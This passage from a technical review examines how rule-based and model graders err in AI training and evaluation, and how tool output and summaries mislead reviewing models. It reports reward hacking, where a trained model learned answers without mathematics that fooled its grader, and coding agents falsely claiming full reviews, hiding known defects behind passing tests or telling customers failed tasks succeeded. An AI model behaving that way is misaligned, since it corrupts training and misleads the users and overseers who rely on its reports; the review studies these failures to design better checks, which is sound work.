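| DeepScaleR | 33 | 9 |
| ORZ-Math | 26 | 8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 26 | 33 |

On Skywork-OR1, where precision fell to about 95%, the reviewer overturned the rule's rejection of more wrong answers than correct ones. General-verifier, a model of the same size that another team had trained as a grader, did much better there, accepting 99 correct answers and 9 wrong ones that the rule had rejected.

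### What happened when the hybrid supplied the reward

Huang and colleagues then used the graders to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives its test scores at the best point of each run, with maths scores averaged over six benchmarks.

| Grader during training | Maths, trained on DeepScaleR | Maths, trained on Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
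| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then the small general-purpose model | 57.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then the same small model after fine-tuning as a grader | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The first hybrid beat the rule alone by 2.3 points and took about a quarter more training time. TinyV, a similar hybrid in Gupta and Joshi's review, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points.

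On fixed data, the fine-tuned reviewer recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, compared with 49% for the model it came from, and its precision was higher. After about 450 training steps, however, the rewards it gave rose sharply while independent grades from GPT-4o fell. The model in training had learned to write answers that contained no mathematics but that the reviewer accepted. On science questions, that model ended slightly below its starting score, while training with the rule alone had produced a gain of five points.

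Fine-tuning a grader doesn't always have this effect, since general-verifier is also fine-tuned and beat the rule alone in all three runs. But when Huang and colleagues tested the graders directly with misleading answers, general-verifier and the small general-purpose model both accepted many of them. The researchers suspect that the model in training wasn't capable enough to discover these weaknesses. A team training a stronger model can't assume its model will miss them too.

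Graders that gave a verdict directly, without writing out their reasoning, were much harder to mislead. Huang and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters in training, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout, though this was a single run. Written reasoning may give a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, because a direct grader with 0.5 billion parameters was just as hard to mislead in the probes.

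### Error rates across the research

The studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, published up to September 2026, report very different error rates.

| Grader and task | Correct answers failed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM), maths with artificial errors | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Weak language model, medical marking criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% |
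| Weak language model, science marking criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% |

Rules that compare answers tend to reject too many correct ones, and language models tend to accept too many wrong ones, but there are exceptions to both. Software tests are fixed checks, yet they often accept wrong code. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, a persistent search found a known-wrong repair that passed every test. When language models wrote more tests to catch such repairs, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

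A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Four configurations of common maths checkers graded the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of grading error matters more than the rate. If a grader passes a share *a* of wrong answers and fails a share *b* of correct ones purely at random, a correct answer earns on average 1 − a − b more than a wrong one. On MATH-500 this difference is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the language model. As long as it is positive, the model being trained should still learn in the right direction, only more slowly. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the trained model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

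Errors do far more damage when the model can trigger them on purpose. In a controlled experiment, a checker passed any answer that contained a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how often the model happened to produce the trigger at the start, and on how much more reward the trigger earned than other answers. In another study, weak software tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on separate tests. The model had no reliable way to produce the wrong programs that the weak tests passed.

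Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most used mathematics tasks, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. It is therefore much less certain how readily today's strongest models find such weaknesses in training.

### HERO: the model ranks answers but can't change the grade

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, present a method called HERO, in which a model adds detail to the rule's grade without overturning it. It uses a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. The score only moves the answer within a narrow band around the rule's grade:

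- If the rule fails the answer: reward = −α + 2α × s
- If the rule passes the answer: reward = (1 − β) + 2β × s

Here s is the reward model's score, rescaled so that among answers to one question with the same grade, the lowest gets 0 and the highest gets 1. With α = β = 0.05, failed answers receive between −0.05 and 0.05 and passed answers between 0.95 and 1.05. A failed answer therefore stays at least 0.9 below every passed one, however highly the reward model scores it. The answer 45° would still fail, though a good reward model would put it at the top of the failed range.

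The restriction is needed because reward models can be poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. On 750 answers that are hard to check, AceMath-7B-RM passed 46% of the wrong ones at a lenient threshold. A strict threshold reduced this to 18% but rejected 38% of the correct answers. The table above gives a rate of 2% for the same reward model on other data, so a team should measure its grader on its own task.

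Tao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 questions that the rule could check.

| Source of the reward | Average on four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Best weighted average of the two | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Averaging the rule's grade with the reward model's score gained almost nothing over using the rule alone. In one run that relied only on the reward model to grade hard-to-check questions, the reward model's scores kept rising while the trained model's accuracy on a separate test fell from about 75% to almost zero within 100 steps.

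HERO's 12-point gain on HardVerify-Math may not carry over to other models. With a second model, HERO scored 28.4 on that test and the rule alone scored 31.6, although HERO did better on the other five tests.

The bands also protect less than they appear to, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the rule fails all eight answers to a question and HERO spreads their rewards evenly from −0.05 to 0.05. The standard deviation is then about 0.033, and the top answer gets an advantage of about 1.5. Narrower bands would not change this, because the standard deviation shrinks with them. When every answer has the same grade, the reward model's scores therefore determine what the model learns. Tao and colleagues see this as a benefit, since the rule alone provides no training signal in such cases, and they found that ranking failed answers helped more than ranking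 passed ones. But it also means that training can reinforce persuasive wrong answers on the questions the model can't yet solve.

HERO also uses the reward model to weight questions, giving those on which its scores vary widely up to three times the normal weight.

HERO suits tasks where the rule accepts most correct answers. Where the rule rejects about half of them, as on Huang and colleagues' science questions, a reviewer that can overturn rejections is more useful, provided the team has tested how easily the reviewer can be fooled.

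### Searching for wrong acceptances before training

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts a software-testing technique called fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of awkward inputs:

1. A program generates answers that contain known types of mistake, such as a conclusion that contradicts itself.
2. A lenient checker and a strict one grade every answer.
3. The program records each answer that the lenient checker passes and the strict one fails.
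4. A developer examines these answers, adds a check for the cause, and repeats the test with new answers.

Ray planted common programming errors in the lenient checkers. These checkers passed 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict checkers passed none. Adding one check at a time showed which fixes mattered most. For tool calls, checking the request's values as well as the tool's name cut wrong acceptances from 75% to 37%.

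He also ran the generated answers through existing open-source checkers. One maths checker passed 10 of 60 wrong answers, all with the same type of mistake. Another passed none of the 60 and accepted all 40 correct answers. A checker for tool calls passed none of 80 wrong requests, but it had been unable to read any of them. A team should therefore report how many answers a checker could process as well as how many it wrongly passed.

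Simple search programs quickly found the planted errors. On maths and tool calls, they earned 97% to 100% of the possible reward from the lenient checkers, but the strict checkers accepted only 15% to 18% of their answers. In 94 of 100 maths trials, they found a wrong answer that passed within two attempts.

Ray didn't train a language model, and the search programs chose from a fixed pool of answers. Fuzzing also finds only the types of mistake its author included. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining a grader on the weaknesses researchers had found prevented the collapses seen earlier in training, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the improved grader 9% to 31% of the time. The team therefore also needs to compare the reward with an independent grader's verdicts during training, which is how Huang and colleagues noticed the problem at step 450.

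### CXBench: both graders must pass

Benchmark designers can do the opposite and let a model fail a run that passed the rule-based checks, but never pass one that failed them. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that handle customer requests in banking, insurance and four other regulated fields. An agent may file the correct bank dispute without telling the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation, so the benchmark grades the result and the process separately.

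To grade the process, fixed rules check things like the order of steps, and a judging model uses a checklist of requirements that depend on meaning, such as not promising an outcome the company can't guarantee. The process passes only if both graders pass it, which is the strictest-verdict rule again.

Seven models produced 840 runs, of which 582 achieved the right result. The published counts show how many of these would have passed under each arrangement.

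| Process grader | Runs with the right result that also pass on process |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 445 |
| Judging model alone | 154 |
| Both must pass | 116 |

The judging model returns a list of findings and an overall verdict, and the two can disagree. A program therefore recomputes the verdict from the findings:

- If any finding is a fail, the verdict is fail.
- If there are findings and all of them are passes, the verdict is pass.
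- If there are no findings, the model's original verdict stands.

This changed only 2 of the 840 verdicts and none of the totals, because the two affected runs had already failed for other reasons. But the step takes little work and is more useful for other models, such as Qwen, which gave self-contradictory dismissals in the sanctions test.

The second rule can also loosen a verdict. A judge may fail a run because of a problem the checklist doesn't cover, and the recomputation would then change the fail to a pass. A team that wants the model only to tighten verdicts should send such cases to a person.

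An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fails but only 23 of its 33 passes, which suggests that its passes are less reliable. Yu and colleagues had used these runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

When a run must pass both checks, a questionable rule can also fail a good run. One CXBench rule requires the agent to read an insurance policy's summary before it checks whether the caller may report a claim. This order comes from the company workflow that the benchmark follows, not from the regulations it cites. Without the rule, one model's successes rise from 18 to 24 out of 120.

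### ProtoArena: a rule's rejection is final

Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoArena*, test whether AI agents can carry out attacks on isolated networks built for the purpose. The grader has to establish whether the agent really produced the required effect, and it works in a fixed order:

1. A program measures the effect. If the result is below the threshold, the run fails.
2. Fixed checks reject runs that, for example, used too many attempts or never interacted with the real software.
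3. The program flags doubtful signs, such as an empty log or evidence that comes only from the agent.
4. A language model reviews the remaining runs, including the flags, and can still fail them.

A run that fails either of the first two steps never reaches the model. The team repeats runs with tool errors or incomplete evidence instead of counting them as failures.

The agent's claim of success doesn't count without independent evidence such as network traffic, but its report that it failed and had no effect is enough to reject the run. This is because an agent has more reason to exaggerate its success than to invent a failure.

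Two judging models reached the same final verdicts as human experts in the cases the experts checked. That agreement supports the successes ProtoArena reports. It doesn't indicate how many real successes the first two steps rejected, because the judging models saw only runs that had passed both.

### What a wrong grade costs in each use

| Error | In training | In evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a wrong answer | Can spread if the model can produce such answers on purpose | Raises the score by one answer |
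| Failing a correct answer | Slows learning and can lower the final level | Lowers the score by one answer, and may affect stronger models more |

Grading errors are also easier to repair in evaluation than in training. If a team finds a fault in the grader after an evaluation, it can regrade the stored answers. If a model has already learned from wrong rewards, the team has to return to an earlier version and repeat the training.

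Letting a model overturn a rule's rejections is therefore easier to defend in evaluation than in training, especially if the team publishes the score with and without the overturned grades. In training, high accuracy on fixed data isn't enough to justify it. The model should first withstand a deliberate search for wrong answers that it accepts, and the team should be ready to stop when the rewards diverge from an independent grader's scores.

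An evaluation can unintentionally become a form of training. A developer who tries 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score tends to favour versions that benefit from the grader's mistakes. The same can happen in a release pipeline if an AI coding agent keeps revising version 4.2 until the reviewing model stops objecting. The agent may fix the flaw, or it may find wording that makes the flaw look harmless. In such a loop, the reviewing model shouldn't have the authority to lift the scanner's hold.

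## How the presentation of a check's output sways the model

A reviewing model reads a check's result as text produced by another piece of code, the formatter, and that text can mislead even when the result is correct. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches an archive of 17,807 documents for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. For 1920, its search tool fetched the first 20 documents and printed "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 for that year. The model could see neither the database nor the code, so it had no way to know about the rest.

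### Four things a formatter can leave out

Jeffries found four kinds of omission in this system:

- **Scope.** A search within one document printed "Searched the FULL text" after reading only the first million characters. One term that it reported as absent began 72 characters past that limit.
- **Completeness.** The count of 20 was the number of documents fetched, not the number that matched.
- **Uncertainty.** An early version of one tool estimated a page number from a word's position in the transcript and printed it as if it were exact.
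- **Origin of identifiers.** Documents and page scans had separate numbering, and nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for some other item. An agent that confused the two got a real scan of the wrong thing instead of an error message.

He then wrote two texts for each of 40 results, one with the omission and one without. Three models each answered a question from each text five times, which made 1,200 answers. The rates below exclude eight cases he used to refine the grading.

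| Omission | Answers with an unsupported claim, faulty text | Answers with an unsupported claim, repaired text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% |
| Origin of identifiers | 100% | 94% |

Some of the remaining uncertainty errors occurred because the repaired text labelled the first page number as an estimate but did not label a second number derived from it. Models sometimes presented the second number as fact.

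Better wording hardly stopped the models from confusing identifiers. When the user asked for a scan number that the output didn't contain, the models offered the document number, even when the text marked it as "doc:1064". Only 7 of 120 answers correctly said there was no scan number. Jeffries concludes that code has to enforce the distinction, for example by making the scan viewer reject a document number.

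The high error rates come from cases selected because the system had failed on them, so the rates don't show how often models go wrong in ordinary use. Some repaired texts also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, and the experiment can't separate the effect of these instructions from that of the added facts.

### Why a second model misses the omission

A team might add a verifier, a second model that compares the first model's answer with the tool's output. Jeffries tested this with one false answer per case, such as that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, three verifiers accepted the false answers in all 90 verdicts when they saw the faulty text and rejected them in all 90 when they saw the repaired text. For identifiers, the repair reduced acceptances only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

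Accepting the answer was arguably reasonable, because the verifiers had to judge whether the output supported it, and the faulty output did. Jeffries therefore took 46 false answers that models had written and varied both the question and the evidence. Two verifiers judged each answer.

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with the tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
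| Does the evidence support the answer? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

The full improvement required both the facts and a question about correctness. The facts alone produced part of it, and the question alone produced none. A verifier in the release pipeline should therefore receive the check record, including the 26 unread files, and judge whether the report is correct. A perfect score is possible but shouldn't be expected in general, because this one came from a small set of answers for which Jeffries supplied exactly the facts that mattered.

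Truncated data also misleads agents that use tools. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail in nine ways while four agents worked on multi-step tasks. When a tool returned only part of the data, with no sign that the rest was missing, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. In one run, the agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, and most agents reported that the data was unavailable.

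What a tool returns when it fails can affect how often the model answers wrongly. Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Partial data led to wrong answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% when the tool explicitly stated that the data was unavailable.

Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced the overall rate of wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but when the data was truncated, the rate went from 38% to 40%. The agents didn't detect that anything was missing. A program that compared the figures in an answer with the tool's output didn't help with truncated data either, because the false total was correct for the rows the agent had.

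A check can also cover less than its name suggests. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which models had to assess spatially impossible evidence. Some called a verification tool that examined only the timing. The tool returned a yes, and these models reported full confidence.

### How readily models accept a tool's output

Models often accept wrong tool output even when they have enough information to reject it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by secretly replacing correct tool results with plausible wrong ones. On average, the models used the wrong content 68.0% of the time for web searches and 35.5% of the time for calculations. On calculations they had solved correctly without a tool, they adopted the wrong result 33.5% of the time.

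In a test of six models, the same wrong calculation result ended up in 40.2% of answers when a tool returned it and in 1.8% when the user supplied it. The source may not explain the whole gap, because the two set-ups also differed in whether the model could call tools. There was no such gap for search results.

Some models identified the problem in their reasoning but did not mention it in their answers to the user. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the calculation runs where they adopted the wrong number. Across searches and calculations, only 4.2% of final answers with wrong content contained a warning.

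General warnings to the model had limited effects. Labelling search results "low reliability" reduced the use of wrong content from 75.4% to 70.3%. An instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced it from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations, but only to 70.0% for searches. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also found only modest gains from instructions to be sceptical. Its agents did worse with persistently misleading feedback than with no feedback. A team also can't count on stronger models to be more discerning. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a trained classifier as a tool, and the stronger models adopted its output more completely.

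### False assurances and false alarms

The studies above do not show whether a model doubts a check's favourable output as readily as its unfavourable output. Liu and Gao tested this with 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They wrote an analyser that produces notes on which safety checks protect a risky operation and which are missing. Eleven model configurations from four vendors then judged the functions in 16,572 audits.

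The main comparison used true and false notes about the same operations:

- A **false assurance** told the model that a vulnerable function contained the missing check. One note cited line 12 as the place where the program checks a number, but line 12 only returned an error code.
- A **false alarm** told the model that a repaired function lacked the check that the repair had added.

The model could refute either kind by reading the function. The table shows the four configurations that Liu and Gao ran first.

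| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged: true notes → false assurances | Repaired functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is based on 29 functions and could be due to chance. Four of seven other models found significantly fewer flaws after false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations and sometimes raised it.

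The models' answers suggest why. A model typically responded to a false alarm by going to the line, finding the check and calling the note a false positive, but it often repeated a false assurance as fact and moved on. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

The model could have disputed many more of the false claims. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Refuting an assurance may still be somewhat harder, because the model has to establish that a check is missing from the code. It refuted every false alarm for 48 of the 57 repaired functions, but every false assurance for only 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones.

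This is a problem for the design in which a model can only make the scanner's verdict stricter. The model is useful there only if it doubts a clean result, which is the kind of result it is least inclined to question. A model that reviews alarms is more likely to check the evidence it gets, although it can still dismiss real alarms.

True notes didn't help enough to outweigh the risk. Showing the two flash configurations every true note changed their accuracy by about two points, which could be chance. The models could read these short functions in full, so notes may help more in a large program.

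### Measuring how far a model defers

Accuracy alone can hide this deference. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable loses little when someone assures it that a function is safe. On the first set of functions, qwen-plus seemed immune, but on a later set it lost 11 points. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes move verdicts towards their own claim, compared with true notes:

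assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The first shift comes from vulnerable functions and the second from repaired ones. If a model followed both kinds of claim equally, the asymmetry would be zero. In the first four configurations, the average shifts were +0.03 and −0.10, giving an asymmetry of +0.13. The negative alarm shift means false alarms pushed verdicts away from "vulnerable".

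Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing those results, so they wrote down their prediction before testing the seven further models. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 across those models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six of them showed it. The exception, kimi-k2.6, leaned so strongly towards "vulnerable" that neither kind of note affected it. The measure reduces the effect of such a leaning but can't remove it.

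A general label on the code affects a model differently from a claim about a particular line. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 percentage points more of the flaws with the "vulnerable" label than with the "safe" label, but also raised false alarms on 32 percentage points more of the harmless functions. Across all the cues in the study, detection and false alarms rose and fell together by almost equal amounts. A label like "passed" therefore mainly changes how willing a model is to object. The change is not always in the expected direction, since GPT-5.2 found fewer flaws after the "vulnerable" label.

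A model that is supposed to give an independent opinion should record that opinion before seeing the scanner's verdict. Liu and Gao tried this order on a development set. It was the only presentation that made true notes measurably useful, though it did little to counter false assurances.

### Verifying each claim in a separate call

In their most promising instruction, Liu and Gao rewrote every assurance as something "to verify", and deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Luck probably inflated the first result, because they had chosen the best of four presentations on the same functions they used to measure its effect.

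They then developed a different method on one set of functions and tested it once on another:

1. A separate call gives a model the function and the analyser's claims.
2. The model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quotes the code that decides it.
3. The auditing model receives the confirmed claims, the unclear ones marked as such, and a list of claims that the code contradicts.

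This raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus was six points, which could be chance.

In development, hiding refuted claims gained 6 points, while listing them as contradicted gained 13. Printing the cited source line beside each note made no difference for false assurances, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances wasn't a solution either, because detection fell 10 points when the removed assurances were true.

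The separate call wrongly refuted only 2% of true assurances but 45% of true concerns about missing protection, which limits where a team should use it. The company could use it to question a scanner result that favours version 4.2, but a "refuted" mark on the finding in export.py shouldn't lift the hold.

### Earlier work in the same conversation

Many pipelines send cases one after another through a single conversation to save money, so the model also reads its own earlier verdicts. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgements about code, comments and meals. He reports that new answers shifted towards the majority of earlier ones by about five percentage points, and that 5 earlier answers had as large an effect as 50. The direction of the shift is less certain than its size, because his formula gives positive scores for a shift towards the majority, but his reported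 average is negative.

In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check 465 mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, so every error the models reported was a false alarm. In some runs, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a different solution. In the control runs, it contained an exchange of the same length on an unrelated task. The request to check the solution was identical in both.

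The earlier audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate for every model and all five wordings of the request, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. To find out whether the models had become more accurate or just more lenient, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested 929 solutions with errors. They used two standard measures:

sensitivity: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

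The function z converts a rate into units of the normal distribution. A higher d′ means the model separates good from bad more reliably, and a higher c means it requires stronger evidence before it reports an error. When an earlier exchange was present, Ministral-3-14B's false alarm rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and its detection rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. By these formulas, the model mostly became more lenient, since c rose from −1.18 to −1.02 while d′ barely moved, from 1.37 to 1.40.

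The threshold rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and 13 of those increases survived correction for multiple tests. No change in sensitivity survived the correction, but the design measured sensitivity only half as precisely. Leniency helped in this case because 41 of the 50 false alarms that the researchers examined were plainly wrong, but it could hurt a team that uses its model to catch rare misses.

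Ministral became even more lenient after an exchange in which it had found and repaired a real error, the opposite of what Temkit's account predicts. But two Gemma models, which the researchers had excluded because framing barely affected them, showed no reduction, and one raised slightly more false alarms. Starting a fresh conversation for every case avoids both effects. In the release pipeline, a model that has just helped to repair version 4.2 shouldn't review the repair in the same conversation.

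### What a check must tell the model

These results lead to a specification for the text that a check passes on:

1. **Scope:** what the check examined, out of what total, and what it left out.
2. **Limits:** every cap on length, depth or number of results, and whether this run reached it.
3. **Checks not run:** each one by name, with the reason, and separate from checks that found nothing.
4. **Uncertainty:** which values the check measured and which it estimated or took from a default, with a label on every value derived from an estimate.
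5. **Origin of identifiers:** a prefix on each number, which later programs enforce.

OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata01* (2023), a standard for scanner output, distinguishes a scanner that crashed from one that found nothing. If the scanner crashes before it produces results, the results field is null or absent, as Golding, one of the standard's editors, explained on its mailing list in 2019. If the scanner runs and finds nothing, the field contains an empty list. A poorly written formatter can show the model "0 findings" in both cases.

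Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) specified XCCDF, a format for security checklists and stored test results. According to Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner*, one scanner that uses XCCDF reports each rule as pass, fail, error, not checked or unknown. The formatter that presents these results to the model only has to preserve the distinctions between them.

The table shows a poor output and a repaired one for version 4.2. The whole example is invented, including the scanner's depth limit, the library check and the identifiers.

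| Item | Poor output | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Scan completed successfully. | Verdict: hold. Rule: any high-severity finding. |
| Scope | Scanned version 4.2. | Read 412 of 438 files. Could not read 26, listed below; their status is undecided. |
| Count | Found 3 issues. | 3 findings in the 412 files read: 1 high, 2 medium. The list below is complete. |
| Main finding | 1042: command injection, export.py, line 88. | finding:1042, from rule:310. Command injection, export.py, line 88. A file name from the upload form reaches a system command. |
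| Uncertainty | Severity: high. | Severity: high, the rule's default. The scanner did not assess whether outsiders can reach this line. |
| Assurance | Database queries are safe. | The rules for database queries matched nothing in the 412 files read. |
| Limits | | The scanner follows data through at most five function calls and reached this limit twice. |
| Checks not run | | Third-party libraries: not checked, because the list of known flaws did not download. |

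Nearly every line of the poor output is accurate, including the first, which a model could easily read as a pass. The line about database queries goes further than the scan can support. The repaired version limits that line to what the scanner observed, so the model still has a reason to look at the 26 remaining files.

The formatter should fill these lines from the check record, and a program should reject any output that lacks one. Jeffries used a similar program to confirm that his texts differed as intended, and it flagged all 40 faulty texts and none of the repaired ones. To find faults in existing formatters, he had coding agents compare each formatter's text with what the code does. They rediscovered the two known faults still present in the archive system and reported twelve more. In OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, coding agents given the same prompt found a tool that reported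 older messages as "not found" when it had searched only recent ones. A maintainer has since accepted the fix.

The company can also test the new wording with a deliberately overconfident statement, such as "Version 4.2 contains no unsafe database queries." A verifier will probably accept the statement when given the poor output, but should reject it when given the repaired output. If it still accepts the statement, as Jeffries's verifiers often did with identifiers, the company needs a rule in code to block such claims.

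## How written summaries soften, inflate or reverse findings

A reviewing model can receive a complete and accurate check record and still misreport it. The table shows nine ways this can happen, using invented lines from the record for version 4.2.

| Distortion | Check record | Faulty summary | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered severity | Command injection in export.py: high | "The scan found a moderate issue in the export feature." | Softening |
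| Added hedge | A file name from the upload form reaches a system command | "In rare cases, a file name might reach a system command." | Softening |
| Dropped hedge | Severity: high by default; reachability not assessed | "Anyone on the internet can exploit the export feature." | Inflation |
| Lost exception | No unsafe database queries in the 412 files read, of 438 | "Version 4.2 contains no unsafe database queries." | Softening |
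| "Not run" told as "passed" | Third-party libraries: not checked | "The third-party libraries raised no concerns." | Softening |
| Reassuring order | Hold; 1 high finding, 2 medium | "The scanner read 412 files and found only three issues, two of them medium. The third is high, so the release is on hold." | Softening |
| Invented cause | 26 files unread; reason unknown | "The scanner skipped 26 files because they contain no code." | Softening |
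| Raised severity | Password in a test file: medium | "A critical leak exposes the company's passwords." | Inflation |
| Inversion | Verdict: hold | "The scan cleared version 4.2 for release." | Inversion |

Some of these distortions can either soften or inflate a finding. Dropping "possible" from a finding inflates it, but dropping "as far as the scanner could follow the data" from a clean result softens what the record shows. An invented cause can make a problem sound harmless or alarming. Arranging statements in a reassuring order is the hardest distortion to catch, because every statement in the summary can be true.

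### Success reports that the evidence doesn't support

Most of the direct evidence comes from coding agents, which report on their own work rather than on someone else's scan. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from a random sample of real conversations with developers. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond them.

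To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they classified another 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 21 of these (6%) misreported the outcome of a check, while 235 (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. In many of the overstatements, a check had passed but didn't cover what the agent claimed. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and told the user it should start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

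In one of the misreported checks, an agent filtered a code checker's output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the checker can print the same line when there are problems.

A true statement about tests can also hide a known defect. In a *DecepEval* (2026) scenario meant to induce deception, an agent found a defect and left it in place. It then reported "All tests passing", which was true because the visible tests didn't cover the defect.

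These errors mostly overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was contradicted. This supports ProtoArena's decision to require further evidence when an agent reports success but not when it reports failure.

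*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of "not run" being reported as "passed". Twelve recent models reviewed sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, in 1,140 runs. All the files fitted into each model's context window, and the prompts did not pressure the models. An agent got credit for a file if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results.

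| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed the gap | 152 | 13% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 36% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading, but the models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59% of the cases where it left files unopened, and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but failed to mention the gap in 66%. Checking only for false statements would therefore have missed most of Grok-4.6's misleading reviews.

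Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Agents may overclaim less often when someone else can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer it had succeeded. In failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. Telecom tasks may also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Counting successful tasks as well, agents falsely claimed success in about 6% of all conversations.

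Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when developers objected to what an agent had done. The agent had reported something inaccurately in 23% of these episodes. That share grew over time, even as the overall rate of problems fell. The count leaves out false reports that nobody noticed, so the true number is probably higher.

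There is much less evidence about summaries that put reassuring statements before bad news. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) counts one such message among its 13 confirmed over-claims. The agent began by saying that it had implemented both functions, and only later disclosed that its own tests had failed. A hurried reader might have stopped before reaching the disclosure.

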